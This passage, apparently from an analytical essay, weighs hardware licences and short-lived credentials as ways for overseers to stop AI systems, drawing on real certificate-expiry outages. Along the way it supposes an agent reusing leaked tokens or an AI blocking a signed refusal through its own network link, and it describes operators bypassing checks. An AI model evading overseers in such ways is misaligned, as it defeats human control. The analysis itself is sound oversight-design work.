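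The issuer would have to run a very large service. One of Petrie's calculations assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licences per block per day. That is two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. If a data centre with 100,000 such chips lost power, its blocks would need 100 million licences before all the chips could work again. A similar surge in demand was part of the reason Microsoft Teams was slow to recover in 2020.

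To allow for broken connections, Petrie suggests licences that last for days and emergency routes such as satellite links or hand-carried storage devices. A longer licence would not help a chip that had lost power, so the emergency routes would always have to be ready.

The public key that verifies licences would be part of the circuit, so nobody could change it. If the issuer lost every copy of the matching private key, the chips would stop permanently. Petrie lists this as a possible attack and recommends encrypted backups in several places. The firmware design is easier to repair because its public key is in the firmware, which the chip's maker can replace with a signed update.

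Having thousands of blocks makes the chip harder to unlock but also gives it more ways to fail. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 10,000 blocks has a one-in-a-million chance of failing to work when it should. About 1% of chips would then have at least one faulty block, which could spoil their calculations. Petrie accepts that flaws in the blocks could prevent legitimate use but expects ordinary chip-testing methods to reduce the risk. Factory tests should catch random defects like these. A design mistake would affect every chip and would be harder to catch if it appeared only under unusual conditions, as Ericsson's expired certificate did at O2.

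Protection against tampering could also stop chips by accident. O'Gara and colleagues discuss enclosures that react to an intrusion by erasing the key a chip needs to start, or even by destroying the chip. They warn that even rare false alarms would matter in a large cluster. If each chip had one false alarm in ten years, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have almost three a day. Tegmark and Omohundro add that attackers could deliberately trigger these reactions to disable the hardware. Unlike a chip whose permission has expired, one that has destroyed itself cannot be restarted with a new licence.

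### Short-lived credentials for AI agents

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to answer customers' emails, and the agent's software opens the mailbox with an access token that is valid for an hour. When the token expires, the mail service rejects the agent's requests, but the AI model can keep running and use any other service for which it has a valid token. If the licence for the chips running the model expired, the chips would stop running it.

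The agent's software usually renews the token without involving anyone. Under OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one program access to another, the software can exchange a second credential, called a refresh token, for new access tokens. The refresh token generally lasts longer than the access token. Short-lived access tokens limit how long a thief can use a stolen one, but they do not make a person decide every hour whether the agent should continue. An overseer would have to keep the refresh token or approve each exchange for that to happen.

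A narrower arrangement is to issue each credential for only one task. GitHub's trusted publishing already does this for automated jobs on npm. If a company did the same for its agents, each agent would lose its access when it finished its task, so somebody who hijacked it afterwards could not use that access.

Tasks that outlast their tokens are the main practical difficulty. A six-hour task with one-hour tokens needs five renewals. If each has a 0.5% chance of failing, about 2.5% of such tasks will be interrupted (1 − 0.995⁵). The software can then try again, ask the user to sign in, or give up, but at night the user may not be awake to respond.

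An interrupted task can cause more problems than one that never started. An agent moving 10,000 customer records between two databases might lose access after 6,000. If it restarts from the beginning, it may copy those 6,000 twice. Developers can avoid this by having the agent record its progress and by making each step safe to repeat. They could also have it check how much time is left on its token before it starts a step that it must not abandon halfway.

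Expiry stops an agent only if the agent has no other means of access. People leave tokens in logs and configuration files, as GitLab warned, and an agent that can read those files may find one that still works. An overseer who wants to stop an agent by letting its permission lapse has to know about every credential the agent can reach.

### A single point of failure

In August 2025, the chip designer Nvidia argued publicly that kill switches in chips create a single point of failure. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the question, because foreign customers may hesitate to buy a chip that somebody in another country can turn off. American export controls had already cost the company billions of dollars in Chinese orders, according to an article republished by CNAS (2024). But Petrie suggested that chip makers might accept licensing if it let them sell to customers whom export controls would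 otherwise exclude.

The objection has merit whatever Nvidia's motives. If many chips depend on one signing key, a thief who steals the key can license any of them, and the issuer can no longer license chips if it loses the key. CNAS anticipated part of the criticism, arguing that operating licences need no secret monitoring or insecure "back door". That is a fair distinction, since a chip can wait for a signed file without accepting outside commands. But the worry about failure remains, because the chip still stops if the file never comes.

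Petrie's two papers contain better replies. The issuer could use different keys for different batches of chips, so that a stolen key would affect only some of them. Several independent organisations could also share the power to sign. How much this helps depends on how many signatures a chip requires. The last column of the table assumes that each signer is unavailable 1% of the time and that their outages are unrelated.

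| Signatures required | Refusals needed to stop the chips | Keys a thief needs | Time when no licence is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only signer's | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| All of three | 1 | 3 | 3% |
| Any two of three | 2 | 2 | 0.03% |
| Any one of three | 3 | 1 | 0.0001% |

Requiring all three signatures gives the best protection against theft, but makes accidental interruptions three times as common as with a single signer. Requiring two of the three is better than a single signer against both theft and interruptions, but one overseer who thought a system dangerous could not stop it alone. The figures assume that the signers do not share software or suppliers. Ericsson's customers in 11 countries lost service at the same time because they used the same product.

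### Renewal as leverage

Whoever signs the licences gains power over everyone who needs them. O'Gara and colleagues warn that regulators with too much control over chips could hinder legitimate business, restrict innovation or infringe personal freedoms. A government might also threaten to withhold renewals in a dispute unrelated to AI safety.

Foreign certificate authorities used a similar power when they revoked Russian websites' certificates in 2026. On 13 June, GlobalSign, a Japanese-owned authority, began revoking certificates, starting with those of companies under sanctions. Ukraine's foreign intelligence service drew wider attention to the case in August. The service claimed that more than 20,000 Russian domains had lost their certificates, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua.

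Ukraine is at war with Russia, so its figures need support from elsewhere. TechRadar's *Russian websites could soon be easy pickings for hackers* estimates that a first wave affected 15,000 to 20,000 domains and a second affected 310 domains of 44 companies, though it relies partly on the same Ukrainian statement. According to The Geek's *Тысячи российских сайтов могут перестать открываться в Chrome и Safari*, the Russian total is lower, at about 11,000 certificates, including some that HARICA revoked. The figures may be compatible because one certificate can cover several domains. Sources on both sides agree that the revocations were large.

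GlobalSign's Russian office and the Russian technology site OpenNET disagree about why the certificates were revoked. GlobalSign's office said that new CA/Browser Forum rules, in force since 4 May, required it to check customers against sanctions lists. OpenNET compared the new rules with the previous version in *Удостоверяющий центр GlobalSign начал отзыв EV-сертификатов у компаний, находящихся под санкциями* and found that the relevant clauses had not changed. The duty had existed since at least 2022 for certificates that confirm a company's legal identity as well as its domain. OpenNET's account is more convincing because it cites specific clauses that anyone can check. It supposes that thousands of sites lost their certificates because GlobalSign, which had relied on an exemption for internet security services, stopped doing so when its lawyers or a regulator took a stricter view of European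 sanctions.

According to TechRadar, some of the affected organisations moved to HARICA and then to TrustAsia, a Chinese certificate authority. Seven large banks switched to certificates from a Russian state root, which no mainstream browser trusts, so their customers have to install the root by hand. Security researchers have warned that the state could use such a root to intercept traffic. Cutting off the sites therefore pushed some people towards a less secure arrangement that foreign authorities cannot control.

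The owner of a licensed AI chip would have fewer options than a website owner. A website can get a certificate from any authority that browsers trust, but a chip with the issuer's public key in its circuits would accept licences only from that issuer. Revoking a certificate is also unreliable, whereas a chip without a new licence would stop by itself. But supporters of chip licensing want the power to stop chips because they expect some AI systems to be dangerous, while the websites relied on certificates for ordinary business.

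Shared signing only partly addresses the fear that governments could use their keys as leverage over customers. Two of three governments would have to agree to cut off a customer, but allied governments often do agree. GlobalSign, for example, was applying both American and European sanctions. A customer outside the alliance would gain little unless its own government, or one it trusted, held enough of the keys.

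The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes a chip design for countries that do not trust one another. The chips would enforce rules the countries had agreed on, and the design would be fully open so that each country could check that no other had hidden an extra switch in it. But the countries would still have to agree on who may change the rules, and a country that could veto every change could use its veto to protect its own dangerous project.

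A customer who fears being cut off can also buy from somebody else, as the Russian sites did. CNAS thought this was manageable for chips because a few allied countries controlled the supply chain for the most advanced ones. That control may not last if other countries develop competitive chips, and they have another reason to try if the chips they import could be switched off from abroad.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

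The American bill closest to these proposals, the Chip Security Act, is mainly about finding smuggled chips. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the version Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 would require advanced chips to have security mechanisms before export, possibly including regular location checks through contact with a server. Exporters would have to report credible evidence that somebody had diverted a chip, tampered with it or used it without authorisation.

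Under the later draft, companies could establish a chip's location by arranging inspections, attesting to where it is, or having it send location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes a duty to track chips and notify the government of suspected diversion. None of these accounts mentions a power to disable a chip.

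The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's staff had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia has since announced that it will require some cloud providers outside the United States to use its own tracking technology.

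In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate had put the Chip Security Act into its version of the annual defence bill, but that the Trump administration had not endorsed the act. In December, the last congressional leader whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the final package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress, which has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, still had to pass the package.

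Under such a law, a chip that missed a location check would keep working, but its maker would have to investigate and perhaps notify the government. A broken connection or an expired certificate in the tracking system would therefore cause false reports but would not shut chips down. Chips would still have to prove their identity to a server at intervals to report their location, and licensing could use the same process. To turn the tracking system into a licensing system, makers would mainly have to add firmware that stops a chip when no valid reply arrives.

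## What the outages imply for AI that needs renewed permission

Nobody has yet run AI chips on renewable licences at scale, so there is no record of how such a system fails. The closest evidence comes from certificates and tokens that expired by accident. A dash in the table means that the accounts of that case don't give the detail.

| Case | What expired | Lifetime | Who could renew it | Time to diagnosis | Time to recovery | Who lost service | Lifetimes afterwards |
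|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Storage, 2013 | Three HTTPS certificates | – | Microsoft | Soon after an alarm at 15 min | 11 h 40 min | Azure customers worldwide | No change reported |
| O2, 2018 | Certificate inside Ericsson's software | – | Only the supplier | About 12 h to a fix | 22 h 42 min | 25 million direct customers and others | No change reported |
| SoftBank, 2018 | The same certificate | – | Only the supplier | 2 h 15 min to find the failing switches | 4 h 25 min | 30.6 million lines | No change reported |
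| Firefox, 2019 | Intermediate for add-ons | About 2 years | Mozilla | – | 15–22 h for most users | Users with add-ons | No change reported |
| Teams, 2020 | Authentication certificate | – | Microsoft | 12 min after first alert | 6 h 46 min after first alert | Users whose tokens had expired | No change reported |
| Let's Encrypt, 2021 | Another authority's old root | – | No single party | Varied | Hours to two months | Mostly programs with old libraries | Extended in advance to 2024 for old phones |
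| GitLab.com, 2024 | Access tokens | Unlimited until GitLab set a date | Each token's owner | – | – | Customers with old tokens | Expiry made optional on customers' own servers |
| Chromecast, 2025 | Device certificate | 10 years | Google | – | 4–11 days | Owners of two models | – |
| Logitech, 2026 | Certificate in Mac software | 5 years | Logitech | – | 2 days to a patch | Mac users | – |
| Microsoft 365, August 2026 | Possibly a certificate (unconfirmed) | – | Microsoft | 1 h 26 min to link it to authentication | 75 h 16 min | Users of Exchange, Teams and other services | – |

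Microsoft's engineers identified the expired certificates behind the Azure and Teams outages early on, but service was slow to return because they needed hours to get working certificates into use. Plans for a failed renewal should therefore allow time to distribute the repair, which in these cases usually took longer than finding the cause.

In most of the cases, the people who lost service could not renew the credential themselves. GitLab's customers could, but many had not noticed that they needed to. AI licensing would deliberately make every operator depend on someone else for renewal, as O2 did, because a system that could renew its own permission would not need an overseer. Unlike O2, the operator would know that the licence existed and when it expired.

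The known lifetimes of these credentials run from about two years to ten, so a long lifetime does not prevent an outage. The outages are not evidence that a short one does, because companies rarely publish an analysis of a certificate that renewed on time, and none of these credentials lasted only hours or days, as an AI permission might.

### How common expiry is as a cause

Well-known failures are poor evidence of how often expiry causes outages, and studies of cloud incidents seldom count it separately. *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, 2022) comes closest, because it examined severe incidents at Microsoft Teams. Satarin (2023) summarises its results in slides of the same name. Of 152 incidents, 27% came from bugs in code and 4.6%, or seven incidents, from authentication failures. Some of those seven may have been expiries. Others could have been classified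 as deployment errors (13.2%) or configuration bugs (12.5%), so expiries could account for more than 4.6% of incidents. The researchers also excluded about 35% of incidents because they lacked a complete written analysis.

Two broader collections, *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) and *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), also have no category for expiry. *Cloud Uptime Archive* found that configuration errors caused most cloud failures in reports from Microsoft's Azure and Google's cloud, followed by overload and network problems. It left Amazon out of this comparison because Amazon had given a cause for only 2.1% of its events. *CloudIR-Bench* gathered 950 public incident reports from five cloud systems. Forgetting to install a certificate is arguably a configuration error, so both collections may well include expiries in other categories.

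Surveys give much larger numbers. *The Human-Machine Identity Blur* (2025) reports that 72% of organisations had a certificate-related outage within 12 months. Its figures for weekly outages match those in SSL Dragon's press release, so both probably come from the same survey. These numbers count organisations, not incidents, so they don't contradict the Teams study. A company with thousands of certificates is part of the 72% even if its only certificate-related outage that year affected a single internal web page.

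*Will You Trust This TLS Certificate?* (2022) summarises an older measurement by Akhawe and colleagues, who found that 1.54% of the certificates they observed failed validation. About 7% of those errors came from expiry, so roughly one certificate in 900 failed because it had expired (0.0154 × 0.07). Most errors occurred because the verifier did not recognise the issuer.

Expired certificates and tokens probably cause a small share of severe cloud incidents. The share could be much higher for a system that has to renew its permission every hour, because it has far more deadlines to miss and stops if it misses any of them.

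The Teams study contains one warning that applies directly to AI that needs renewed permission. Engineers most often restored service by rolling back to an earlier version, which fixed 22.4% of the incidents. This rarely helps with an expired credential, although it did at SoftBank. In about 30% of the incidents, poor documentation, poor procedures or manual deployment also caused delays after engineers knew the cause.

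### A fault or the purpose

A website's certificate is meant to be renewed every time. Certificate authorities occasionally refuse customers, for instance because of sanctions, but when a site goes down because its certificate expired, its owner, its visitors and usually the authority all want it back. With AI that needs renewed permission, the overseer must be able to refuse. The AI may therefore stop because the overseer withheld permission, which is what the arrangement is for, or because a renewal failed and nobody intended the stop, which is a false stop.

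An accidental lapse and a deliberate refusal can look the same to an operator, because in both cases the permission has expired and no new one has arrived. Engineers at O2 could assume that any way of restoring service was a good one, but an engineer who restores an AI system after its renewal was refused has overridden the overseer's decision.

False stops could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose 1,000 systems each renew hourly, and one renewal in a million ends in a false stop. These figures are invented, but one in a million is already a very good failure rate. The systems would make 8.76 million renewals a year and have about nine false stops. If the overseer refused one system a year, about nine in ten stops would be false. Operators would learn to treat a stopped system as a broken one and to look for a way around the check.

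People looked for workarounds in the outages described above. Azure's customers switched to unencrypted HTTP, Chromecast owners set their phones' clocks back, and the Tor Project told users how to turn off the signature requirement. Catchpoint offered its customers a setting that ignored certificate errors. These were sensible responses to an accidental outage, but they would also have worked against a deliberate refusal. A chip that enforces its own licence would be harder to bypass, so operators would probably pressure the issuer instead.

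### The trade-off between outages and refusals

Suppose a permission lasts for a time L and the system renews it at intervals of r. If L is 24 hours and r is 1 hour, a system that renews at 12:00 has permission until 12:00 the next day and is next due to renew at 13:00. If the renewal service breaks down at 12:59, the system has 23 hours and one minute left. In general, a system will survive a breakdown of up to L − r, which is the renewal margin.

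If the service works but the overseer decides at 12:01 to refuse the system, the permission it received a minute earlier is still valid. The system can therefore run for almost 24 more hours, and in general a refused system can run for at most L.

Writing D for the longest breakdown the system must survive, the two statements combine into L = D + r. The overseer can make r smaller by renewing more often, but L can never be shorter than D. **An overseer who wants systems to survive a day of silence has to accept that a refused system may run for at least a day.**

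The next table applies this to real failures. Its last two columns show what permission a system would have needed and how long it could have run if refused.

| Failure | Duration | L with hourly renewal | L with daily renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let's Encrypt stops issuing, May 2026 | 2 h 26 min | 3 h 26 min | 26 h 26 min |
| SoftBank, 2018 | 4 h 25 min | 5 h 25 min | 28 h 25 min |
| Teams, 2020 | 6 h 46 min | 7 h 46 min | 30 h 46 min |
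| O2, 2018 | 22 h 42 min | 23 h 42 min | 46 h 42 min |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | 23 h 50 min | 24 h 50 min | 47 h 50 min |
| Microsoft 365, August 2026 | 75 h 16 min | 76 h 16 min | 99 h 16 min |

An AI that renews its permission every hour would need each permission to last about 24 hours to keep running through an outage like O2's, and more than three days to keep running through the Microsoft 365 outage of August 2026. The August duration is measured from the official start to the 3 September update in which Microsoft declared all impact resolved, as copied in IsDown's *Outage in Microsoft 365* (2026). By then, the remaining trouble affected less than 1% of the infrastructure. Based on the times Suped gives, the permission would need to last only about 68 hours.

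These repair times are only indirect evidence of how long a failed renewal service would take to repair. Let's Encrypt's pause is the only entry in which a service that issues renewals stopped, and it was the shortest. The others show how long large, well-staffed companies took to repair telephone switches, authentication systems and mail gateways. A service that only signs permissions might be simpler to repair, or it might be harder if thousands of chips in several countries depended on one carefully guarded key.

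The November outage, which had nothing to do with expiry, shows how little margin a limit leaves when it is based on past failures. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* gives its active period as 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day, which is 23 hours and 50 minutes. A 24-hour permission renewed hourly would have covered O2's outage with 18 minutes to spare. In November, each system would have had between 23 and 24 hours left when the outage began, so the permission would have run out for five systems in six.

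The figures also leave out the surge of overdue requests after a repair, like the surges that slowed Microsoft's recoveries in 2020 and November 2026. A careful overseer would add several hours to D to allow for it.

For a fixed L, renewing more often lets a system survive longer breakdowns without letting it run any longer after a refusal. A 24-hour permission renewed every 12 hours survives a 12-hour breakdown, and one renewed hourly survives 23 hours, while a refused system can run for at most 24 hours in both cases. Hourly renewal takes 24 requests a day instead of two, which matters for Petrie's chip designs, where each licence may use up a fuse or each chip may need thousands of licences. Once r is down to an hour, renewing even more often adds less than an hour to the breakdown the system can survive.

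A single lifetime L for all AI systems would be a poor choice, because the right L depends on how much harm a false stop and a late stop would each do. In a year with one breakdown like O2's and one refusal, an eight-hour permission renewed hourly would leave every system idle for about 15 hours. A 24-hour permission would keep them all running, but the refused system could run for 16 hours longer. If the systems answer customers' emails, stopping all of them for 15 hours is plainly worse. If one of them could do serious and irreversible harm within an afternoon, even eight hours is too long, and the overseer needs some other way to stop it.

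### Remedies and their cost in stopping power

#### A signed refusal

The overseer could refuse permission by sending a signed message, and the system would then stop within minutes. If the system received no message, it would assume a fault and keep running until its permission expired. The overseer could then reasonably grant permissions that last 24 or even 76 hours.

A similar distinction would have helped O2 and SoftBank. SoftBank's switches restarted because monitoring data was missing, although they had received no command to stop carrying traffic.

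A signed refusal works only if it arrives, and an operator who wants to keep running can block it. So can an AI system that controls its own network connection. The permission check then receives nothing, and the system runs for the full 76 hours. Browsers' online revocation checks have the same defect. The overseer can ask for a signed acknowledgement and send someone to the data centre if none arrives, but a missing acknowledgement does not itself stop the chips. A signed refusal therefore makes stops much faster when the operator cooperates, but leaves the worst case at L. If the overseer issues longer permissions because signed refusals are available, the worst case becomes longer too.

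Each refusal also needs a number or a date. Without one, someone could replay an old refusal to stop a system that has since regained permission.

#### Staggered expiry

Different expiry dates would have limited the damage at Azure in 2013 and at GitLab. Hourly renewal already staggers when permissions expire, but only across one hour, so the whole fleet still stops almost together after a long breakdown.

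Spreading the stops further requires different lifetimes. Suppose they range evenly from 12 to 36 hours instead of all being 24. In a breakdown as long as O2's, almost half the systems would stop, whereas none would have stopped with equal lifetimes. In a 30-hour breakdown, about three-quarters would stop instead of all of them. The drawback is that a system refused renewal could keep running for up to 36 hours, so the overseer should give the longest permissions to the least dangerous systems.

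#### A second renewer

If a certificate authority stops issuing certificates, a website can get one from another authority, as customers could have done during Let's Encrypt's pause. Microsoft used a similar backup on 28 September 2020, when a faulty update disabled Azure Active Directory. According to ZDNet's *Microsoft's Azure AD authentication outage*, engineers noticed the problem within five minutes and began moving some work to a backup authentication system over the next half hour. The backup did not yet cover all key services.

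A backup has to be separate from the system it backs up and large enough to take on its load. The faulty update of 2020 was meant for an internal test group, but a defect in the deployment system sent it to every group at once. A second renewer that took its updates from the same system could have failed with the first. In November 2026, the backup arrangements contributed to the failure. Microsoft (2026) lists a shift of Teams traffic onto Exchange Online's gateways among the conditions that triggered it, and Microsoft's systems then moved traffic from failed servers to those still working.

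A second renewer would not have helped O2, which did not know that there was anything to renew.

If either of two renewers can grant permission, a system refused by one can ask the other. The renewers can prevent this by sharing a list of refusals and checking it before signing. But they then have to decide whether to sign when they can't reach the list. Signing anyway may give a refused system permission during a network fault, while declining to sign makes the list a new single point of failure.

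#### Reduced service

A system could lose only some of its abilities when its permission runs out. Ericsson's switches could have kept carrying calls and data without their health monitor. PCs with expired Secure Boot certificates already work roughly this way, since they still start but miss later security fixes.

For AI chips, reduced service could mean lower speed. Suppose a chip has full permission for eight hours and may then run at a tenth of its speed for another 68. It stays in service for 76 hours, just short of the 76 hours and 16 minutes needed in August 2026. A project refused renewal would get at most 8 + 6.8 = 14.8 hours' worth of full-speed computing from it instead of 76. This trade-off suits an overseer who worries about the training of a large model, but not one who worries about an agent that needs only a few minutes of computing to send a harmful command. In that case,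 it makes more sense to limit what the agent can do. An email agent, for example, might keep sorting messages but lose permission to send any.

The reduced mode has to take away abilities and leave the safeguards. Tor Browser did the reverse when it lost NoScript.

#### A repair channel that does not expire

A repair channel with a credential that outlasts the others would have helped Logitech's customers and people who had reset their Chromecasts.

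People also need a way to find out what is going on. ZDNet noted that in September 2020 many administrators could not read Microsoft's updates because the dashboards required the sign-in that had failed. Everywan concludes that alerts and monitoring data should not depend on the system being monitored.

A channel that works without permission is an obvious target, since anyone who controls it may be able to restart a system that has been refused permission. The overseer can limit this risk by restricting the channel to delivering signed renewals and signed firmware, so that it can't start the AI's own work. Whoever holds the key that signs the firmware can still change the rule that makes the chip stop. That person in effect has the power of a second overseer, so the firmware key should be protected as carefully as the key that signs permissions.

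#### Drills

Of these remedies, drills weaken the power to stop a system the least. Setting a test clock forward would have exposed the problem at O2, SoftBank and Firefox. Azure's engineers spent five and a half hours developing an emergency certificate replacement, and rehearsing one beforehand might have saved much of that time. ZDNet reported that Microsoft made its rollback drills broader and more frequent after the September 2020 outage, in which corrupted data caused an automatic rollback to fail.

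In ordinary operation, systems renew their permission thousands of times a day and are never refused, so an overseer could go years without learning that some of them ignore a lapsed permission. To find out, the overseer could run a drill that withholds renewal from a few systems, then check that they stop on time and later start again. Operators would have to accept brief planned interruptions. They might also mistake a real refusal for a drill, so the overseer should give them a way to tell the two apart.

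### Expiry of the overseer's own credentials

The overseer's tools also need certificates and tokens. Google Cloud Monitoring raised false alarms when the old root certificate expired in 2021. An AI overseer would be worse off if a monitor stopped receiving data without warning while the AI system kept working.

Suppose the overseer renews permission automatically unless the monitor raises an alarm. A monitor with an expired certificate raises no alarm, so the arrangement fails open and the renewals continue without monitoring. If the overseer instead renews only after a good report from the monitor, an expired certificate stops the AI system, as one stopped SoftBank's switches.

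A grace period for the monitor is a possible compromise, but its length adds to L. If renewals continue for four hours after the last good report and each permission lasts 24 hours, a system could run unobserved for up to 28 hours. The monitor's credentials should also expire on a different date from any the AI system uses, so that the overseer can still observe the system on the day when a fault in the system's own credentials is most likely to make it misbehave.

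### The pressure to lengthen lifetimes

People affected by an outage complain, while an overlong permission causes harm only if an overseer refuses to renew a system's permission and the system does damage before the current one expires. One would therefore expect permission lifetimes to get longer over time. The clearest example is the opt-out GitLab offered after its tokens expired. npm also raised its planned maximum from seven days to 90 after hearing from maintainers, and Let's Encrypt obtained three more years of trust to support old phones.

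Something similar happened to a time limit outside security. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that during the November 2026 outage, Exchange Online doubled how long it retries undelivered messages, from 24 hours to 48. The outage had come within minutes of the old limit. Extending it was clearly right, since the worst result was a late email. An overseer would feel the same pressure but could not extend permissions on systems that the broken renewal service could not reach, and so would be tempted to issue longer ones beforehand.

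Some operators ignore an end date that nobody enforces. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) examined 152,137 internet addresses at which people had exposed Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer. Of the 21,963 that completed an encrypted connection on the usual port for secure websites, 2,127 (9.68%) presented an expired certificate, though the machines were still running. Some of those certificates may belong to other programs on the same machine, and an unattended server doesn't show what an operator under pressure would do.

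There is also good evidence on the other side. After the outages up to 2024, the CA/Browser Forum voted for 47-day certificates with no votes against. npm's rules became stricter overall. After their own outages, SoftBank and Microsoft promised to track expiry dates better. Let's Encrypt let its cross-signature lapse in 2024 once most phones no longer needed it.

Whether a short lifetime is kept after an outage seems to depend more on who sets it than on how bad the outage was. Browser makers can impose short-lived certificates on the web because they don't run the websites that go down. GitLab had to keep the customers whose jobs had stopped, and those customers could change the expiry dates on their own servers anyway. These few cases aren't proof, but they suggest that a chip maker selling licences to its own customers would relax its time limits sooner than a regulator would.

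A regulator might resist longer permissions for too long. If false stops have no consequences for it, it has little reason to run a reliable renewal service, and operators would have good grounds to demand longer permissions or exemptions. It could reduce these demands by publishing how often its service fails and by compensating operators for false stops, much as Microsoft credited Azure customers in 2013. Both measures would also give it a reason to make renewals reliable before agreeing to longer permissions.
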